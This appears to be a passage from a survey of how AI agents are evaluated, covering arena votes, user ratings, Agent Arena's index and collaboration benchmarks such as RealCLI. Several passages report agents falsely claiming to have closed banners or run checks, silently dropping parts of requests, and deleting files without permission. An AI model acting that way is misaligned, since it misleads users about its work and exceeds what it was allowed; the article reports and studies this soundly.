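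The votes also suggest what users care about. Correctness was the best predictor of which agent won. When users marked both runs as correct, they had no consistent preference for the one with fewer steps or shorter waits. In 100 sessions that the researchers examined closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, because it had understood the request, completed part of the task, or noticed and tried to fix its own mistakes.

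Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than agents that asked none or many. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that users value a well-timed question. This is plausible because requests averaged only about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. But the agents they name as using questions well, Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, also ranked high overall, so some of the advantage may come from better agents being the ones that ask one or two questions. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same agent with and without the option to ask.

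### How far voters agree

A ranking means little if voters tend to disagree with each other. Wang and colleagues had three people independently label 100 runs and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The α was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found lower agreement for agents that browse the live web. It collected 109 votes on five models, then showed 25 of the tasks to new raters, who could choose either agent or a tie. Raters made the same choice 57.6% of the time, or 83% when ties were excluded. The new raters' majority choice matched the original user's vote on 63.2% of tasks, and on all of them when ties were excluded. So people mostly agreed on which agent was better, but not on when the difference was small enough to call a tie.

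Anupam and colleagues also asked two models to judge the same 25 tasks. GPT-4o matched the original vote on 68% and o4-mini on 58%. The researchers call this a sizable gap between models and people, but with ties included, GPT-4o did slightly better than the new human majority. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on how ties are counted, and 25 tasks are too few to settle it. GPT-4o did better, at 79%, when it read only the text record of each run, without the animated screenshots.

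In DSArena, a larger and more recent test, three 2026 models judged 500 pairs of data analyses and matched the human vote in 66% to 67% of them, where guessing would give 50%. Rankings based on the models' votes correlated only 0.46 to 0.64 with the ranking based on human votes, so replacing the voters with any of these models would have changed the leaderboard considerably.

### What wins votes in data science

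In DSArena, users upload their own data and ask a question about it. Each user chooses one model and the site adds a second, without showing which model produced which result. Both produce a full analysis, which takes 12 minutes on average and ends in a report of about 13 pages. Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months.

Users could tick reasons for their choice. Of those who did, 60.9% ticked "More complete", 48.5% "More accurate", 31.8% "Better charts" and 11.1% "Faster". Sun and colleagues then tested which measurable features were associated with winning, controlling for the competing models and the other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures was associated with 1.68 times the odds of winning, compared with 1.58 times for tables and 1.59 times for running time. Word count and page count had no clear independent association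 with winning.

Charts can make a report more useful, but they can also distract from mistakes. In 37 pairs, all three model judges rated one report as having better figures and the other as more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5% of these pairs, while the models chose it in 68% to 78%. In one pair, a user preferred the report with stronger charts although, according to two of the models, the other handled incomplete survival data properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. Still, people with a practical question may reasonably prefer the report they can understand.

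This comparison is somewhat unfair to the users. The models decided which report was more correct, so they naturally tended to vote for it. A statistician who checked the 37 pairs independently might agree with the users on some of them.

### Errors that voters cannot see

The most serious weakness of these votes, as the DSArena result suggests, is that people can reward only what they notice. In another example, Anupam and colleagues found that voters ranked DeepSeek-R1 first of the five models, although it was the only one that could not see screenshots. In separate tests with pop-up banners, it consistently reported closing banners that it had not closed. There is no evidence that these false reports won it votes, but a user who skims a replay could easily believe them.

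The problem gets worse as runs get longer. The new raters in BrowserArena spent an average of 57 seconds on each decision, enough to see whether an agent reached the right page but not to check a long analysis. In Computer Agent Arena, the researchers cut 100 pairs of runs to their first 15 steps and had people vote again. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the original ones, so the agents' ranking depended partly on how much of the run people saw. Wang and colleagues suggest that even their limit of 50 steps may disadvantage agents that plan well over long tasks.

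Arenas try to remove careless votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed published figures, although it compares chat models that AI agents had trained, not runs by the agents. It counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and it excluded its authors' votes. It also included pairs in which one answer was off-topic, and voters caught that answer in 100 of 102 cases. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed the checks.

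CoArena's rules also give less weight to votes from people who favour the left-hand side, because the site shuffles the sides and such a habit can't reflect a real preference. People who often vote too fast have their votes reduced too, to as little as a tenth of the normal weight. These checks catch people who aren't paying attention, but they don't help when an attentive voter has no way of knowing that a number in a report is wrong.

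Arenas can also adjust for features that attract votes, such as length and formatting. In RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 points to 1,161, but after the adjustment the two were almost level at 1,095 and 1,094. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and the adjustment removes credit for that too.

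### One scale for many tasks and voters

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single rating can describe each agent. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 4 to 1. If C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit all three results. This can happen even when every judge is consistent, if the three pairs were compared on different kinds of task or by people who wanted different things.

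One answer is to publish separate leaderboards. BASALT rated each task separately before averaging, so readers can see that KAIROS did well mainly on the waterfall task. Sun and colleagues refitted the ratings for each reason that users had ticked, and found that Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts, GPT-5.6 Sol on accuracy, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on code. Huang and colleagues left battles with web search out of their main ratings because answers with citations look different from ordinary ones. But each split leaves fewer votes per leaderboard, so the uncertainty intervals are wider.

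Minimum vote counts prevent the worst errors from small samples. If an agent has won its only three comparisons, its estimated strength has no upper limit, because a higher value always fits the votes better. CoArena therefore withholds an agent's fitted rating until the agent has 30 rated comparisons. It also widens the uncertainty intervals when a few people cast many of the votes, and publishes no intervals when there are too few voters to estimate them.

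Rules of this kind can't make the voters or their tasks representative. The paid participants in Computer Agent Arena already had experience with AI tools, and 45.5% of the starting states users chose were in the Chrome browser. The researchers also removed tasks that need an account or a payment, which excluded much of what people might want such an agent to do, such as booking a trip or answering email. Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge that a ranking based on one mix of tasks doesn't apply to another.

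They also note that in a new arena, the person who submitted a task is often the only one who judges the comparison. CoArena drops that person's vote once someone independent votes. This helps prevent a few active users from dominating the results, but it also discards the opinion of the one person who knows what the request meant.

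## Measuring agents through ratings and signals from everyday use

In pairwise arenas, people watch two runs and choose between them, which few would want to do in the middle of their own work. An alternative is to give each user one agent for that work and measure how it went. Users give explicit feedback when asked, such as a star rating or a click on "approve". They also give implicit feedback without being asked, such as when they write "no, you misread the file" or save the agent's code to a shared project.

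Ratings and signals from everyday use both come from real tasks and are easy to collect, but most users never rate anything. PULSE, a method tested on a coding agent, fills in the missing ratings with predictions. Agent Arena, a public leaderboard, assigns models to users at random and combines several signals.

### Collecting and predicting ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues designed PULSE to compare versions of an agent that people already use (*How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ICML 2026). They tried it on the web platform of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

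PULSE starts by asking users to rate the agent's work. Each time the agent stops, the chat window prompts the user to give one to five stars to the work done since their last command. If a user gives several ratings in one session, the session's rating is the average of those ratings.

Next, a model learns to predict a session's rating from 15 features. Chen and colleagues found these features by showing sample sessions to language models, asking what distinguished high ratings from low ones, and having experts merge and refine the suggestions. The features are the number of messages the user sent, the user's tone, the type of task, seven possible faults (such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little), and five actions in git, which programmers use to save and share versions of their code. GPT-5 mini identified the tone, task and faults by reading the user's messages, and a program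 counted the rest.

The best predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was off by 1.02 stars on average, and its predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings (0.29). Three language models that read the whole session did worse, with average errors of 1.70 to 2.05 stars and correlations of at most 0.23. They predicted lower ratings than users gave, and OpenAI's o3 rarely predicted five stars.

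### Combining real and predicted ratings

The last step uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023 that combines a few real measurements with many predicted ones. For one version of the agent, the estimated average rating is

estimate = *Ȳ*(rated) + λ × (*f̄*(unrated) − *f̄*(rated)).

*Ȳ*(rated) is the average of the real ratings. The other two terms are the average predictions for the unrated and the rated sessions, and the weight λ sets how much the predictions can change the result.

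Suppose that users gave an average of 4.10 stars, and that the model predicts an average of 4.00 for those same sessions and 3.90 for the unrated ones. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate is

4.10 + 0.8 × (3.90 − 4.00) = 4.02.

Judging by the predictions, the rated sessions happened to go slightly better than the rest, so the estimate falls. The predictor does not have to be accurate on average. If it were half a star too low on every session, both averages of predictions would fall by half a star and their difference would stay the same. PULSE calculates the weight from how closely the predictions follow the ratings and how much they vary. A useless predictor should therefore get a weight near 0, leaving only the real ratings.

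To compare two versions of an agent, PULSE makes this estimate for each and subtracts one from the other. The 95% interval for the difference is

difference ± 1.96 × √(σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of rated sessions and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the variation that remains after the predictions have explained part of it. Better predictions leave less variation and so give a narrower interval.

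Chen and colleagues report intervals that were on average about 40% narrower than those of a plain A/B test, which assigns sessions to two versions at random and compares only the real ratings. In their four tests, the intervals narrowed by 6%, 23%, 61% and 69%.

The larger reductions are hard to reconcile with such a weak predictor. When unrated sessions greatly outnumber rated ones, a predictor with a correlation of *r* should shrink the interval to about √(1 − *r*²) of its original width. For *r* = 0.29, that is a reduction of about 4%. A 40% reduction needs a correlation of about 0.8, and a 69% reduction about 0.95. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the predictor explains the sessions in each test. Intervals can also be too narrow when a predictor is applied to sessions it learned from, because its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new ones. Results that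 are significant only with the narrower intervals therefore need more caution than those that a plain test also supports.

### What happened when the agent changed

The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users, who sent a median of 10 messages per session. Users rated 1,747 sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars. Each new conversation received one version of the agent at random, and each test ran for two to three weeks.

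| Change to the agent | Plain A/B test (95% interval) | PULSE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Hidden plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Different memory threshold | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

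These figures come from the full results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat larger effects for the two model changes, 5.86% and −7.83%. A difference of 5% is roughly a fifth to a quarter of a star. All three models are from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the paper is now mainly of interest for its method.

The lower ratings for GPT-5 are the best-supported result, because they were also significant in the plain test. Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over its predecessor and the benefit of a visible plan are significant only with PULSE's narrower intervals. In the planning test, the agent wrote a task list at the start of a complex job, showed it to the user and updated it as it worked.

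The memory test compared starting to replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary after 80 steps and after 120. Summarising earlier should save about half a cent per step. Chen and colleagues conclude that it does so without making users less satisfied, but the test shows only that they did not detect a difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than that of either model change. For the same reason, their conclusion that the choice of model matters more than the software around it is plausible but not well established.

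Behaviour during the sessions does not clearly explain why users rated GPT-5 lower. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages to GPT-5 and 19.2 to Claude Sonnet 4. The agent pushed code (sent it to a shared copy of the project) in 45% of sessions with GPT-5 and 61% with Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's users gave up earlier. Yet their messages less often indicated a misunderstanding (18% of sessions, compared with 28% for Claude) or unfinished work (35%, compared with 46%). People who write less have fewer chances to mention a fault, but some may have written less because they had less to correct.

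### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

Chen and colleagues also sorted the sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven types of task. The two measures differed most on writing a program from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19.0 points on the benchmark but trailed by 17.9% in users' ratings. On repairing the automatic checks that run when code changes, GPT-5 led by more than 20 points on the benchmark and more than 20% in users' ratings.

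The paper reports a negative correlation between the two sets of differences, giving it as −0.11 in one place and −0.18 in another. However, the seven pairs of numbers it prints have a correlation of about +0.30. Seven pairs are too few to show reliably whether the correlation is positive or negative.

The individual comparisons are uncertain too, since some are based on as few as 35 ratings. With 35 ratings per model, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, and only the two differences just described are larger than that. There is good evidence that users rated GPT-5 lower overall even though it did better on most of these benchmarks, but this does not show that users' ratings tend to fall as benchmark scores rise.

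Some of the disagreement over writing programs from scratch may arise because the benchmark gives the agent a complete specification, while people on the OpenHands site may start with only a rough idea.

### Random assignment in Agent Arena

Data on which agents people choose can't show which ones work best, because users differ in what they need and what they can pay for. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scored 50 agents on 18 public signals, including downloads, GitHub stars, social media comments and published benchmark scores. Benchmark performance and adoption were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. OpenAI Codex ranked second among the 11 agents with a published score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but it received zero for adoption because it had no public repository or package whose users could be counted. Gao and colleagues treat the zero as a limit of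 their measurements.

Agent Arena avoids this problem by picking a model at random for each new session. It does not tell the user which model it picked. Arena (2026), the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, launched the site in June. Users bring their own work, and an agent can search the web, write files and run commands. In one week around the launch, users brought about 160,000 tasks, of which 17.5% were coding, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning.

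The original leaderboard combined five signals:

| Signal in June 2026 | What it measured | In the November index |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints | Still included |
| Steerability | Whether the agent's fix satisfied a user who had corrected it | Now covers every reply that can be judged |
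| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from an error it had caused | Replaced by Bash Reliability, based on failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist | No longer included |

Bash is a program for controlling a computer through typed commands. When a command fails, the computer reports the error to the agent and the session's record shows it, so this signal does not depend on the user noticing the failure.

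For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a particular model than with a model picked at random from the pool. For model *t*, this treatment effect is

τ(*t*) = E[*Y*(*t*) − *Y*].

*Y*(*t*) is the result a session would have had with model *t*, *Y* is its result with a randomly chosen model, and E is the average over sessions. Nobody can observe the same session with two different models. But because assignment is random, the sessions that got model *t* should resemble the others in everything except the model, so their average result can be used to estimate the average if every session had used model *t*.

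Arena does not always give every model an equal share of sessions, for instance when a new one arrives. It therefore gives each session the weight *w* = *q*/*p*, where *p* is the probability with which its model was actually chosen and *q* is the probability if all models were equally likely. The estimate is

τ̂(*t*) = Σ*ₜ* *wY* / Σ*ₜ* *w* − Σ *wY* / Σ *w*.

The sums marked *t* cover only sessions with model *t*, and the others cover all sessions.

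Suppose that models A, B and C succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions, and that A gets half of the sessions while the others get a quarter each. The raw average is 62.5%, because A counts twice as much as each of the others. Weighting A's sessions by 2/3 and the rest by 4/3 makes the models count equally and lowers the average to 60%. A's effect is then +10 points, B's is 0 and C's is −10. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80% joins, the average rises to 65% and A's effect drops to +5, although A's success rate has not changed. Scores from different months are therefore hard to compare.

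Arena then averages the effects over the signals. At launch, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort came first with +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. Because the average combines task success with the commands needed to recover from an error, +10.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 completed 10.7 more tasks per hundred.

### What the causal estimate assumes

The method requires models to be assigned at random, with a known probability greater than zero for every model. It also requires that one session not affect the result of another, which may not hold if a bad experience with one model leads a user to expect less of the next. So far Arena has varied only the main model. When it starts to vary other parts of the agent, such as its tools or instructions, it plans to choose each part independently so that it can estimate their effects separately.

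A session must also keep its assigned model. According to a help page that Arena (2026) updated on 18 November, the system may switch to a different model if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This helps users, but it can make unreliable models look better than they are. The original model gets credit for another model's work if Arena counts these sessions towards its rating, and its record omits some of its worst sessions if Arena excludes them. Arena could avoid this by counting each switch as a failure of the model that was replaced.

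Finally, every result must be observed, or at least which results are missing must not depend on the model. Two of the original signals broke this rule because of how Arena defined them. Steerability covered only replies to a correction, and Bash recovery covered only sessions with an error. If model A needs correcting on 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 5, while model B needs correcting on 40 and fixes 30, the old definition gives B 75% and A 50%, although B leaves twice as many problems unsolved. Random assignment makes the two sets of 100 tasks comparable, but the models' mistakes then determine which of those tasks count.

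Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges both problems and records the company's fixes. Since 30 September, Steerability has covered every reply that can be judged, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections also count more heavily than a single one. Since 12 October, Bash Reliability has counted failures per command, including sessions without failures. The old signal also treated any successful command after an error as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the error.

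The new Bash signal relies on a language model to decide whether a command failed and whether the agent was to blame. The simple rules it replaced treated some correct tests as failures and missed errors that other commands hid. But model judges can also be biased. Arena (2026) reported in September that model judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people did. Judging whether a command failed depends less on taste than choosing between two answers, so this bias may be smaller here.

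### The current index

The 18 November update renamed the ranking the Agent Arena Index. Arena now gives equal weight to four signals: Task Completion, Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. The first three depend on how users react, so users' opinions determine most of the score.

Arena has also changed how it presents scores. Its August leaderboard (Arena, 2026) still gave percentages and covered 49 models, with Claude Opus 5 first at +12.19%. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, gives scores in points and covers 69 models and about 1.06 million coding sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,329, all at their maximum reasoning effort.

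These models were never compared in head-to-head votes, so a 107-point lead should not be converted into a probability of winning, even though the points resemble the chess-style ratings of pairwise arenas.

On Task Completion, the top three are almost level, with Sonnet 5.5 at 1,346, Fable 5.2 at 1,338 and Opus 5.5 at 1,334. If the total is a simple average of the four signals, Fable must average about 1,537 on the other three. Its overall lead therefore comes from praise, fewer corrections or fewer failed commands. Someone who cares mainly about finished work might prefer Opus, whose median cost per task is $8.60, compared with $33.11 for Fable.

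### Who gives feedback

Only about 5% of the sessions in the PULSE study have a rating. Chen and colleagues compared these sessions with the unrated ones on all 15 features. People who gave ratings sent more messages. If one picks a rated and an unrated session at random, the rated one has more messages about two times in three. The other differences were small or negligible. The ratings came from nearly 1,000 people, not just a few enthusiasts.

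This is reassuring only about what the features measure. A user who quietly gives up after two messages and one who quickly gets the right answer may leave similar records. The predictor was trained only on rated sessions, so it can't detect lower satisfaction among users who had similar sessions but left no rating. Suppose the unrated sessions in the earlier example would have averaged 3.50 stars. With 5% of sessions rated, the true average would be about 3.53, but the estimate would still be 4.02.

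Prediction-powered inference assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. It corrects for prediction errors and for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance, but if the people who rate differ systematically from those who don't, adding more sessions would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A comparison of two agents can still be accurate despite this problem if the same kinds of people rate both. If raters give both agents half a star more than silent users would, the difference between the agents stays the same. But the agent may influence who gives a rating, which can bias the comparison. This could have happened in the test of GPT-5, since its users sent fewer messages and people who send fewer messages are less likely to rate.

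Agent Arena has the same weakness, despite random assignment. Suppose two randomly assigned models each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks. For the first, 10% of users click to approve or disapprove, whether or not the task succeeded, which gives 60 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or 60% approval. The second ends its work with a cheerful summary that leads 20% of satisfied users to click, while dissatisfied users still click 10% of the time. It gets 120 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or 75% approval, even though the models are equally good.

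Publishing the share of sessions with feedback for each model would help readers spot such cases. A stronger check would be to pick some sessions at random, pay or press those users to give a rating, and compare their ratings with the volunteers'. Repeat users also complicate both projects, because several sessions by one person are not independent evidence.

### Pleasing work and correct work

Even if every user gave a rating, the ratings would only measure what users thought of the work. Low ratings often reflect real problems. Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated errors, such as failed tests and missing software, and users grew more frustrated as they tried to fix them. High ratings are weaker evidence that the work is good. Satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether the agent pushed code, and pushed code can still contain mistakes.

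The predictions have the same limitation. The language model that labelled faults for PULSE relied on signs in the user's messages, so it did not count bugs that the user never noticed. The user's tone was also one of the predictor's two most important features. An agent that leaves people in a good mood would therefore tend to get higher predicted ratings as well as higher real ones.

Agents sometimes give users a false impression of their work. When a request had several explicit parts, Arena found that agents covered all of them 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% of the time and silently dropped one 8% of the time. A user who believes everything is done may well click "approve", which rewards the agent for hiding the unfinished work. Agents also gave way easily when corrected. They sounded firm in 26% of cases but declined to make the change in only 2.7%. If the user is mistaken,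 an agent that makes the change anyway can earn praise and a good Steerability score even though the work got worse.

In October, Arena (2026) introduced a separate Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It counts actions the user did not authorise, claims about the user that the evidence contradicts, and false claims that a task is complete. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks that they had not. These failures do not directly lower a model's score in the main index, so a reader has to consult both indexes.

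Users' reactions still have some value as a measure of quality, because users know what they asked for, and correct code that nobody wanted is no help. But neither project regularly has an independent expert check a random sample of approved work, which would show how often satisfied users have accepted something wrong.

### Who runs the studies

Both projects come largely from the platforms they study. Six of the PULSE paper's ten authors list OpenHands as an affiliation, which gave them access to thousands of real users. They compared versions of their own product, so they had no obvious reason to favour one model over another, but they did have an interest in showing that their method and platform work well.

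Arena's commercial interests are broader. In October, Arena announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It also uses its leaderboard's credibility to promote its own product, Max, which chooses a model for each request, by citing Max's results in Agent Arena. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an April policy for the pairwise arenas, states that companies can test unreleased models on the site and that Arena shares conversation data with them to help improve those models. A company could use this data to tune a model to what the site's users like.

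Chen and colleagues plan to release their own code and an anonymised table of features, but they can't share users' code for privacy reasons. Other researchers will be able to recalculate the effects and intervals, but not judge whether a five-star session produced a working program.

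## Benchmarks in which a person and an agent share a task

Signals from everyday use show how people react to an agent, but every user brings a different task, and much of what users do with the agent's work happens outside the chat window. To study the collaboration directly, researchers give a person and an agent something both can work on, record what each does, and score the collaboration as well as the result. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind, and benchmarks from 2026 extend it in several ways.

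### A workspace that both can change

In Collaborative Gym, a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse tables of data. They have a chat and a shared workspace. When planning a trip, both can edit the draft itinerary in the workspace, but each one's search results stay private. For data analysis, they share a notebook in which either can run code.

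Neither has to wait for a turn. The person can edit the itinerary while the agent looks for hotels, or send three messages in a row. People can see such changes on the screen, but a language model does nothing until a program calls it, so the system sends notifications:

- to both, when someone changes a shared part of the workspace;
- to one of them, when only their private part changes;
- to the recipient, when a message arrives;
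- to both, when nobody has done anything for a set time.

After a notification, the agent can work on the task, send a message or wait. Waiting is a separate action, so the trajectory shows when the agent chose to wait.

Shao and colleagues score the result and the process separately. For the result, they measure the delivery rate, which is the share of sessions that end with something in the editor within 30 steps, and task performance, which is the quality of the delivered work on a scale from 0 to 1. For the process, they measure how evenly the two partners share the initiative and, with real users, how satisfied the person was on a scale from 1 to 5.

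### Results with simulated and real users

In the simulated condition, GPT-4o played the user on 312 tasks. It had information the agent lacked, such as a budget limit or the headings a text should have. Shao and colleagues tested agents based on four models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced. Each agent had three versions: one that worked alone, one that could also send messages and wait, and one with an added planning step, in which the model first decided whether to act, send a message or wait.

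Agents with the planning step usually did better work than the autonomous ones when they delivered anything, but they often delivered less. In travel planning, the autonomous GPT-4o agent delivered 87.3% of the time with an average quality of 0.591. With the simulated user, it delivered 73.5% of the time with an average quality of 0.667. The quality score leaves out sessions that delivered nothing. If they count as zero, the averages are

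0.873 × 0.591 ≈ 0.52 alone and 0.735 × 0.667 ≈ 0.49 with the user,

and the advantage of collaboration disappears. The same happens in data analysis (0.40 alone, 0.39 with the user), while collaboration keeps its lead in related work (0.56 alone, 0.64 with the user).

In the real condition, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with the GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Every session delivered a result, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people making sure the job got finished. Participants then compared the joint result with one that an autonomous agent had produced from their opening request. They preferred the joint result for 86% of trips (95% interval 76% to 96%), 74% of data analyses (62% to 86%) and 66% of related-work sections (53% to 79%).

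These win rates probably overstate the benefit of collaboration, because participants judged work they had helped produce and the autonomous agent did not receive anything they added after the first message. The comparison also does not show whether participants would have done better without an agent.

Three of the researchers examined 150 sessions from each condition for failures. In 65% of the real sessions they found failures of communication, such as an agent that worked for a long time without telling the user what it was doing. In 40% they found failures of situational awareness, such as repeating a question that the user had already answered. (The paper's abstract gives 80% for the latter, but its detailed results show that 80% is the rate of communication failures with simulated users.)

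### Who takes the initiative

To measure how evenly the partners share the initiative, a language model labels each chat message. A message counts as taking the initiative if it proposes what the other should do, or if it gives concrete information or asks a concrete question to establish shared understanding. Answering a question or repeating one does not count. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two partners' shares of these messages, the score is their entropy, a measure of how even a split is:

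*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂).

In one travel session, the agent took the initiative five times and the user six times, for a score of 0.994. A session in which the agent took the initiative once and the user three times scores 0.811. If only one of them takes the initiative, the score is 0.

According to the conference abstract of *Collaborative Gym*, an agent needs more than the ability to send messages to take the initiative appropriately. In simulated data analysis, for example, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that could send messages scored only 0.02 without a planning step and 0.74 with one.

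Sharing initiative more evenly does not always improve the work or make users more satisfied. On the related-work task, the planning step raised the Llama 3.1 agent's initiative score from 0.10 to 0.70, but the quality of its work barely changed (0.675 to 0.679). On data analysis, its initiative score rose from 0.23 to 0.62 and quality fell slightly. With real users, initiative was most even in travel planning (0.88), but people were most satisfied with data analysis (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for travel).

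The score is also the same whether the agent leads or the user has to keep directing it. In the related-work task with real users, initiative was split least evenly (0.63) and satisfaction was lowest (3.06). Shao and colleagues explain that these users often knew the field, had strong views on how to organise the papers, and had to instruct the agent step by step, so the uneven split reflected an agent that needed too much guidance. An equally uneven split could come from a user who is happy to answer a few questions and leave the rest to the agent.

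### Professionals' own projects

For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working on problems from their own jobs, whereas Shao and colleagues chose their three kinds of task themselves. Each KOLAB problem had to require at least an hour of work, five connected steps and professional judgement. Each participant recorded two sessions of about an hour, for a total of 115 hours. Participants worked mainly with Claude but could use any other software.

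The screen recordings show what people did with an agent's work outside the chat. In one session, an architect asked Claude for a floor plan and then rebuilt the walls in a design program, keeping the general layout but correcting the route through the lobby. Annotators labelled this contribution "modified". Of the 692 contributions they labelled, people adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%.

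Kolab tests whether a model that watches the recording can forecast what the person will do with a contribution the AI has just delivered. It does not rank agents by how well they collaborate. An agent that could make such forecasts might ask a question before handing over work the person would reject.

The forecasts receive an F1 score for each label, which is high only if the model finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The overall score is the average over the three labels, so rejections count as much as the more common adoptions. Always predicting adoption scores 0.265. With video alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.39, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra, tested on about half the cases, scored 0.51. When the recording also showed the person's response, the models only had to recognise it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.68.

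Gemini 3.1 Pro overestimated adoption, predicting it for 71% of the contributions that people later rejected. Showing the models more of the earlier work did not consistently improve their predictions.

### The same task with and without a user

Since every professional in Kolab had a different problem, the recordings can't show how an agent would have done alone on the same task. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison with 101 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as cleaning data or repairing a server. In execution mode, the agent gets the full specification at the start. In collaboration mode, a simulated user played by the model GLM-5.3 reveals the specification in pieces. A program checks the final result the same way in both modes.

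The user also follows a script with about six planned situations per task, such as casually adding a large unrelated job, insisting on a risky operation, or asking whether all the checks passed when one has failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then uses a checklist to judge how the agent handled each situation.

Liu and colleagues ran 11 models in three agent programs (Claude Code, Codex and Terminus-2), making 33 configurations. In Claude Code, the models passed 47.4% of tasks alone and 46.8% with a simulated user. In SWE-INTERACT, by contrast, strong models lost almost half of their successes when a simulated user joined them. A likely reason for the difference is that RealCLI's simulator has to deliver the whole specification before it may end the session. Agents also get ten hours with the user, compared with six alone.

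The averages are similar, but many individual results changed. With the user, 17.9% of runs succeeded where the solo run had failed, and 18.5% failed where it had succeeded. Some of these changes would also occur if the same agent tried the same task twice.

Liu and colleagues calculate the collaboration score in four steps:

1. An agent passes a situation in a task only if it meets every checklist item that applies.
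2. Across all tasks in which that type of situation arose, the agent gets 1 if it passed at least 75% of the time, and 0 otherwise.
3. These ones and zeros are averaged within five areas: making the work understandable, accepting direction, checking results and recovering from errors, being honest about risks and limits, and safety.
4. The average of the five areas is the collaboration score, *S*.

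The joint score, *J*, is the pass rate with the user, *R*, multiplied by the collaboration score, *S*. Claude Opus 5 in Terminus-2 had the highest joint score, about 37.6%, with a pass rate of 62.4% and a collaboration score of 60.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 49.5% of tasks but had a collaboration score of 17.1%, for a joint score of 8.5%.

Liu and colleagues present the joint score as a steep fall from the pass rate in execution mode, which was 58.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. But multiplying the pass rate by anything below 100% lowers it, so the joint score shows a fall for any agent that collaborates imperfectly. The joint score also does not give the share of tasks on which an agent both succeeded and collaborated well, because two agents with the same *R* and *S* could differ in how often they did both on the same task.

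The 75% threshold exaggerates small differences. Each type of situation occurs in about 12 tasks on average, so nine passes earn full credit and eight earn none. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 53.5% on collaboration in Claude Code and only 14.6% in Terminus-2.

In 91.0% of successful runs with the user, the agent failed at least one collaboration check. Each run includes several checks, so an agent can handle most situations correctly and still fail at least one check in most runs. For example, an agent that handled each of six situations correctly two times in three, independently, would fail at least one in 1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91% of runs.

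### How much the human takes part

RealCLI compares a task with and without a user. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate degrees of human involvement. The agent works alone at the first of five levels, and a human confirms key steps at the second. The two are equal partners at the third. The human leads with the agent's assistance at the fourth, and drives the work throughout with the agent on call at the fifth. A configurable persona determines how the human participant behaves, which lets researchers repeat the same task at different levels.

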